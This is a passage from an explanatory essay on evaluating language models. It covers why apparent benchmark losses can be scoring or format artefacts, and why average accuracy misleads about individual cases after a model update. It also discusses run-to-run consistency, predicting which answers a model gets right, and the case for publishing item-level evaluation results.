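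The brevity experiment doesn't correct for this, because it used the same 115 problems and mostly the same models. Since the models used greedy decoding, repeating the original prompt would largely reproduce the errors that got the problems selected. Any new prompt could remove some of those errors, so part of the 26-point gain could be regression to the mean. The larger models' lead in mathematics and science could also be regression to the mean, since larger models are usually better at both. These results come from only 13 mathematics problems and 11 science problems.

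A fair test would use some models to choose the problems and others to measure the effect. It would also include a reworded prompt that doesn't ask for brevity and report results for the other 1,370 problems. Hakim calls the reduction in the gap an upper bound, but for a different reason: the larger models in the experiment were chosen partly because they were especially prone to overlong answers.

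The brief prompt also changed the format of the answers, not just their length. For multiple-choice questions, it included an instruction to give a letter and one sentence of explanation, while the original contained only the question. The scoring program marked a response wrong if it found no clear choice, so some of the gain may come from answers that were easier for the program to read. A manual check found that the program read 98.5% of a random sample correctly, but its errors could be far more common among problems selected because large models seemed to fail them.

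The results for BoolQ, the yes-or-no questions about a passage, also fit the theory poorly. It was the only benchmark where responses to the selected problems were significantly longer than responses to ordinary ones, but also the only one where brevity didn't narrow the gap, which rose from 23.5 to 24.3 points. Overlong answers probably cause some errors, but the experiment can't show how many.

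### A loss that disappeared with a different prompt

In their August 2026 study of models that reason in Greek, Kirouane and Petrocheilos compared 12 fine-tuned models with the original. All 12 seemed to have lost some common sense, scoring 3.0 points lower on average. When the researchers asked the same 300 questions again but requested only a letter as the answer, the fine-tuned models scored 1.7 points higher than the original. The researchers withdrew the claim that fine-tuning had damaged the models' common sense.

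The drop's appearance in every model was weaker evidence than it looked, because the models shared much of their training and answered the same questions, so the same artefact could have affected them all. The important result is that the loss went away. The 1.7-point lead amounts to about five questions and may be chance. However, the letter-only format isn't neutral for every kind of question. On logic problems, it lowered even the original model's score to 29.6%, below the 33% expected from guessing.

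Missing answer lines caused other apparent losses. The fine-tuned Qwen model often left out the final answer line specified in the prompts. Its mathematics score was 9.6 points below the original model's, but the gap was only 0.2 points among responses that included the line. On commonsense questions, the gap shrank from 6.6 to 4.0 points, so missing lines explain less of the loss there. The responses without the line may have been to harder questions, which would make these comparisons too favourable to the fine-tuned model. Later reinforcement learning reduced the share of responses without the line from 24% to 2.5%.

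Scoring programs can also misread a correct answer. An early version of Kirouane and Petrocheilos's program took the last option mentioned in a response as the answer. A model that gave the right letter and then explained why the others were wrong could lose the point. On one set of questions, this created a false difference of 29.8 points between two models. In Greek, 17.500 means seventeen thousand five hundred, but the program read the full stop as a decimal point and marked five correct answers wrong out of 1,100.

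To identify such losses, researchers can keep the model and the question the same, change only the requested form of the answer, and read the full responses. If the original responses contain the right answer, the problem is the scoring or the format. If the right answer appears only after the prompt changes, the model still has the knowledge but doesn't reliably use it with the original prompt.

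### Real losses and losses on the score sheet

Interference can reduce a model's actual ability, so that it may become less likely to answer correctly however the question is phrased. If the reference answer is wrong, only the score falls, because the model's improvement is counted as a failure.

When the old model was right for the wrong reason, the user loses a correct answer, but the model may not have lost any ability. For example, the small models that always said "yes" to the logic questions never had the skill being tested. The copying task is different, because the smaller models did follow the instruction to copy a sentence exactly. The larger models stopped doing so, but they may still be able to if the prompt is clearer.

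Some changes in the form of an answer matter to users, and others affect only the score. A person who reads "17.500" in a Greek response has the right answer, even if the scoring program marks it wrong. A missing final line is harmless to that reader too, but it can break software that depends on it. If a long explanation leads a model to the wrong conclusion, the error is real for anyone who uses that prompt, even if a shorter explanation would have avoided it.

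Rereading the saved responses and verifying the reference answer take the least work. Trying new prompts and altered questions takes more, and repeating the training takes the most. Working in that order removes the false losses before anyone tries to explain them. None of these studies applied all the checks to one set of lost answers, so the share due to each cause is unknown.

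## What average accuracy says about a single case

Someone who reads that a new model scores higher on a benchmark may conclude that it will be at least as reliable on their own task. Written out, the argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The new model answers more of the benchmark's items correctly than the old one.
2. My case resembles the items in the benchmark.
3. Therefore the new model is at least as likely as the old one to get my case right.

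Whether this inference works depends on what "resembles" means. It works if the case is a random draw from the benchmark's source and the user knows nothing else about it, because each model's chance of getting the case right is then its benchmark accuracy, apart from sampling error.

Often, though, "resembles" means only that the case is on the same subject, which is a much weaker claim. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) reports that models' performance varied widely even between prediction tasks built from the same dataset, so success at predicting one field was a poor guide to success at predicting another.

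The conclusion can also fail when the user knows whether the old model got the case right. Suppose a firm gets the same 1,000 inputs every day, and an update raises accuracy on them from 80% to 85% by fixing 110 answers and breaking 60. For simplicity, each model always gives the same answer to the same input.

| Old model's answer | Inputs | New model right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 800 | 740 | 92.5% |
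| Wrong | 200 | 110 | 55% |
| **All** | **1,000** | **850** | **85%** |

The update raises the chance of a right answer from 80% to 85% for an input picked at random, but lowers it from 100% to 92.5% for an input that the old model gets right. The 85% figure is correct only if we don't know, or ignore, whether the old model gets the input right.

When a model samples its answers, one past success on an input is weaker evidence that it will succeed there again, because even an unchanged model may not repeat it. A long run of correct answers on that input would justify much more confidence in the old model, and a new model's better average on other inputs is a poor reason to replace it.

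### What a broken answer costs

If each fixed answer is worth *g* to the firm and each broken one costs it *c*, the update is worth 110*g* − 60*c*. The update is a net loss when *c* is more than about 1.83 times *g*.

The threshold is the number of fixed answers divided by the number of broken ones, so updates with the same gain in accuracy can have different thresholds. With the same five-point gain, it would be 6 if the update broke only 10 answers and 1.33 if it broke 150, the most that these accuracies allow. In Xu and Wu's tests of the upgrade from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the ratio of improved to worsened items was 1.6 on SuperGPQA, 2.8 on Omni-MATH hard and 1.4 on IFBench. Xu and Wu counted items whose probability of success shifted, by varying amounts, so these ratios give only a rough idea of the threshold.

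A newly broken answer can easily do more harm than a newly fixed one does good, because people stop checking what has always worked. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* gives the example of a doctor who uses a 95% accurate system to predict which patients will return to hospital. After a year, the doctor has learned to trust it on elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98% accurate but makes its errors on elderly patients, where the doctor no longer looks for them.

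The same paper tested this with a game in which workers hired online decided whether objects were defective. An AI called Marvin advised them and was right 80% of the time. Its errors followed a rule that the workers could discover, such as being wrong about every blue square. Workers earned 4 cents when they accepted right advice and lost 16 cents when they accepted wrong advice. They could also pay for a guaranteed correct answer, which left them with a net reward of zero.

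These payoffs show where the difference in cost comes from. The table applies them to the firm's 1,000 inputs for three ways of using the advice.

| Advice the user accepts | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | $0 | $10 |
| Only where the old model was right | $32 | $20 |
| Only where the model in use is right | $32 | $34 |

A user who accepts every answer gains from the update, because each broken answer costs 20 cents, each fixed one gains 20 cents, and more answers are fixed than broken. A user who has learned where the old model is reliable also loses 20 cents on each broken answer, but at first gains nothing from the fixed ones because they no longer rely on the model for those inputs. This user loses $12 each time they go through the 1,000 inputs. Once they learn the new model's errors, they make $2 more per round than before the update, so it takes six rounds to recover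 the loss from one round of following their old habits.

In the experiment, each session had 150 objects, and Marvin's accuracy rose from 80% to 85% halfway through. For one group, the new error rule covered only part of the old one, for example "small, blue and square" instead of "blue and square", and the players' earnings improved. For another group, the new rule included objects that Marvin used to get right. Those players did worse than they would have with no update, because they had to learn the errors again.

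The game exaggerates some things, because the penalty for a wrong answer was deliberately high and players had no knowledge of their own to help them spot one. But players learned the right answer after every decision and could adjust quickly, whereas a doctor may wait weeks to find out whether a patient comes back.

In *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, the full version of this work, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) also tested classifiers for three high-stakes tasks and found that ordinary retraining did not produce compatible updates. In the worst case in the short version, a classifier that predicted hospital deaths was retrained on 5,000 examples instead of 200, and was then right on only 40% of the patients its predecessor had got right. Its accuracy could therefore have risen only if the predecessor had been right on fewer than 62.5% of patients. The retrained classifier was better at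 ranking patients by risk, but the short version does not report the accuracy of either one.

Penalizing new errors during training made the updates more compatible. Accuracy fell only slightly up to a point, then by increasing amounts. The size of the loss depends on whose experience the developer wants to protect. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) fitted the penalty to individual users, which improved the trade-off between compatibility and accuracy by 3.9% for one simulated user and 60.5% for another.

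### The case for averages

One good reason to go by the average anyway is that many flips are noise. If a model has an even chance of getting an item right, the user could never rely on its answer, so they lose nothing when it changes from right to wrong. Better models may also have fewer such items. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) ran two models, Luna and the stronger Sol, three times each on finding the cause of faults in software systems. The share of cases solved at least once was only 2 to 7 points higher for Sol, depending on the method. But the share solved in some runs and not others fell from 32–36% for Luna to 7–8% for Sol, so the share solved in all three runs was at least 26 points higher for Sol.

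This is a strong reason not to treat every flip as a loss. But it doesn't apply to an input that the old model has answered correctly a hundred times, because the success probability there is far above one half. It also doesn't explain the declines that Xu and Wu found after allowing for chance.

A second argument is that every update makes some cases worse. A developer who waited for an update that broke nothing might never release one, and all the old errors would remain. In the firm's case, waiting would mean giving up 110 right answers to keep 60.

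That justifies releasing the update, but not replacing the old model without warning. The developer can keep the old version available, say which kinds of input got worse, and perhaps send some risky queries back to the old model, as Sheng and Lu tried. Comparing 110 with 60 also assumes that all the answers matter equally, which the cost ratio puts in doubt.

A user with many varied inputs will see roughly the average change in accuracy. If each input independently has a 6% chance of going from right to wrong and an 11% chance of going from wrong to right, a user with 20 inputs has about a one in five chance of ending up with fewer right answers. With 100 inputs the chance is about 9%, and with 1,000 it is close to zero.

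But users get the average gain only if their inputs have the same mix as the benchmark. Llama 3.1 scored higher overall than Llama 3, for example, but Cacioli found it worse at physics. A user who asks only physics questions can ask thousands without getting the average gain. Repeating an input doesn't help either. If the firm's 1,000 inputs recur daily, the same 60 answers are wrong every day.

Average accuracy is the right guide for a developer choosing a default model, or for someone whose queries are varied, equally important and similar to the benchmark. For someone with a fixed set of inputs, a record of past results on those inputs is better evidence.

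### Harder questions improved, easy ones still failed

Users without such a record often expect a model that can do hard things to do easy ones. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) tested that expectation on 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families, up to the 2023 version of GPT-4. The tasks were addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and practical edits to text or data. Each question had a difficulty score based on what people expected to find hard, and each model received it in 15 wordings.

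Larger models and models trained to follow instructions were more accurate, and accuracy fell as questions got harder, as people would expect. But almost no model had a range of easy questions on which it never failed. For example, models that could add numbers with 50 or more digits might still fail at "Add 3913 and 92". GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on medium and hard questions, with no clear gain on easy ones except in science, where it answered the easy questions almost perfectly.

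Zhou and colleagues also separated wrong answers from avoidance, where a model doesn't answer the question. Models trained to follow instructions avoided far fewer questions, but often gave wrong answers instead. The older models were less cautious than this comparison suggests, because "avoidance" included irrelevant text. Still, a user would notice irrelevant text more easily than a plausible mistake. In a second experiment, people who checked the models' answers often accepted wrong ones. They missed few enough errors for safe use only on easy additions and a range of anagrams.

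The newer models did become more reliable in one way, because their results depended less on the wording of the question. Zhou and colleagues measured all of these changes between models for groups of questions at each level of difficulty, so the measurements don't show how many individual questions an older model answered correctly and a newer one got wrong. The study also left out models that use tools or extended reasoning, so it is best read as a record of how models developed up to 2023.

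### One model's answers from run to run

Much of the newer research runs the same model on the same task several times. This measures how much one model's results vary between runs. Even when researchers compare that variation across models, they aren't measuring whether a later version fails on cases an earlier one got right.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, studied agents, which are models that carry out tasks by taking actions such as searching the web or changing a booking. They ran 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic five times on each of 165 general-assistant tasks (a benchmark called GAIA) and 26 customer-service tasks (from τ-bench). For each task, with *p* the share of successful runs, they define

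outcome consistency = (2*p* − 1)²

and average it over all tasks. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, one that succeeds four times in five scores 0.36, and one that succeeds three times in five scores 0.04.

The formula is the same as 1 − 4*p*(1 − *p*), so it can be turned into a rate of chance flips. An average consistency of 0.8 means that *p*(1 − *p*) averages 0.05, and about 5% of tasks would go from success to failure between two runs of the unchanged agent. (Five runs understate the scatter by a fifth on average, so a better estimate is 6%.)

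Rabanser and colleagues found that consistency was low across all the models, and that overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of releases while accuracy rose much more. Recent models' stated confidence matched their average success rate better, but on GAIA it was no better at distinguishing successes from failures, and for some of the newest models it was worse.

They argue that capable models are sure to be reliable only when their accuracy is close to perfect. Below that, one model may always fail the same tasks while another with the same accuracy fails different ones on each run. Users can learn which tasks to avoid only with the first model.

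Consistency depends on accuracy more than they suggest, though. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time, or fails 90% of the time, has an average consistency score of at least 0.64, while one that succeeds half the time could score zero. They report that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, which may be partly because small models always fail many tasks.

*APIFlow-Bench* (2026) gives a more favourable picture. It ran 19 models five times each on 467 tasks that require a long chain of dependent calls to other software. Each model completed between 85% and 92% of the tasks at least once, but the share completed all five times ranged from 42% to 86%. For the leading models, this share was only 1.8 to 3.8 points below average accuracy, compared with 26.3 points for GPT-5.4 mini.

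A gap that small means the leading models mostly failed the same tasks each time. If a model had a 90% chance of success on every task, it would pass all five runs on only 59% of them. The type of task may explain part of the disagreement with Rabanser and colleagues, who also saw larger gains on structured customer service tasks than on GAIA's open-ended questions.

Rewording a request can affect a model's success more than repeating it. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) counted a success only if a model followed an instruction in all of ten similar prompts. On word-count instructions, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 96% by the ordinary measure to 88% by this one, and Qwen3-32B's fell from 83% to 40%.

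A model can give the same answer every time and still be wrong. In *When Stability Fails* (2026), three language models had to select genes that passed a statistical test. They gave nearly identical answers every time, but some of those answers had no genes in common with the correct list. For a single case, repeated runs can therefore show whether to expect the same answer again, but its correctness has to be checked against the truth.

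### Predicting success before asking

Without help, people are poor at predicting which questions a model will get right. According to *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), people in an earlier test predicted GPT-4's successes only slightly better than chance. A user who could predict them reliably would have little need for the model's average accuracy.

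In *PredictaBoard*, Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues (2025) tested whether software can do better. They trained small classifiers, which they call assessors, to estimate from a question the chance that a given language model would answer it correctly. The assessors were given neither the answer nor the model's internal state. The study combined 41 language models with 12 types of assessor, for 492 pairs.

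On MMLU-Pro, most assessors were only slightly better than random, and the best had an AUC of about 0.7. The practical test was what share of questions a user could keep while holding the error rate below a set limit. With a limit of 20%, the best pairs of model and assessor kept a good share. That share dropped sharply at 10% and was near zero below 5%. Results were worse on a different benchmark, which is closer to the situation of a user with a new kind of case.

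These assessors were simple, and the strongest language model was a 2024 version of GPT-4o, so the figures are not an upper limit. A model's own output can also help a user decide which of its predictions to trust. The 2025 study of probabilistic prediction found that models' probabilities for individual cases were poorly calibrated, but their more extreme predictions were more often right, so a user could act on those and ignore the rest.

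Pacchiardi and colleagues also explain why a model with a better average can be the worse choice. They imagine a driving system that always detects pedestrians by day but often misses them at night, and another that misses fewer overall but at random. The first is safer because the driver knows when to take over. Their experiments concern the errors of one model at a time. Predicting which answers an update will break is a separate problem, and confidence only partly helps with it.

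### What evaluators can report besides accuracy

The simplest addition is the share of all test items that changed in each direction, as in "Accuracy rose from 80% to 85%; 11% of items were fixed and 6% broke." This takes one line and needs no new test runs if both models answered the same items. Readers can then divide 11 by 6 to see that the update stops being worthwhile when breaking an item does about 1.8 times as much harm as fixing one does good.

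Those counts need a baseline from rerunning the old model under the same conditions, to show how many of the flips could be chance. *HEPToolBench 1.2* (2026), which tests whether models can operate particle physics software, shows how little work this can take. It ran ten models five times each on its 31 tasks, and 82.5% of the model-task pairs had the same result every time. The other 17.5% changed at least once in five runs. Fewer would change between two runs, so a baseline has to use the same number of runs as the comparison.

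Repeated samples also reveal failures that one run can miss. *Beyond accuracy* tested 12 models three times each as tools for automating medical assessments. Several were flawless whenever they finished the task but failed completely on at least one run, so a single test could have ranked them among the best.

A few right answers on a very important input are weak evidence that the model is reliable on it. The table shows the highest failure rate that is still plausible, at the 95% confidence level, after an unbroken run of right answers.

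| Right answers in a row | Failure rate could be as high as |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 6% |
| 300 | 1% |

Few evaluators can run every item 300 times. A firm could run all of its inputs a few times and reserve the 300 runs for those where a mistake would be expensive.

### Releasing results for every item

Users can't tell from any of these figures whether their own kind of case got worse, because that requires the results for each item. In April 2026, *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* argued that evaluators should publish the items, test conditions, model responses and scores by default, wherever law and ethics permit. Every evaluation already produces this material, but evaluators routinely discard it once they have the average. To show that sharing it is feasible, the paper introduced OpenEval, a public collection of over 10.7 million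 responses from 444 models to more than 160,000 items, all in one format.

Grouping test items on which the same models tend to succeed can help show what a benchmark measures. One old test of simple deduction has questions such as what Emily the wolf is afraid of, given that wolves are afraid of mice. When its items were grouped this way, the groups largely followed the correct answer. In one group, all 240 items had the answer "sheep", and in another, 326 of 329 had "wolf". Scores therefore seem to depend partly on which animals a model tends to name. An update that changed this tendency could make a whole group of correct answers wrong and another group of wrong answers correct, while the average stayed the same.

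The data would also let users look up items like their own cases before switching models, and let regulators check a developer's claims without relying on the developer's summary.

The most serious objection is contamination. Published test items can end up in training data, and a model trained on the answers will score too well. The paper argues that openness also helps developers filter out known test items and helps outsiders check whether they did. It also suggests withholding some items, limiting access to verified researchers, or delaying publication. The first part of this reply depends on developers wanting to filter. The other safeguards are stronger, and counting flips requires even less disclosure. An evaluator can publish an identifier for each item and whether each model got it right, without revealing the questions or responses.

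Cost is a smaller problem for a single evaluator, who has already paid for the responses and only has to convert, check and upload them. Shared formats and conversion tools reduce that work. Maintaining a common archive takes continuing effort from many groups, as the paper acknowledges, and that effort needs funding.

Confidentiality is harder to get around. Licences prevent the release of some test items, and a hospital can't publish its patients' notes. Publishing only the mark for each item would protect the content, but outsiders couldn't judge whether an item resembles their own case. An organisation with private inputs can instead run the old and new models on them and keep the results, provided the developer keeps both models available long enough to compare them.
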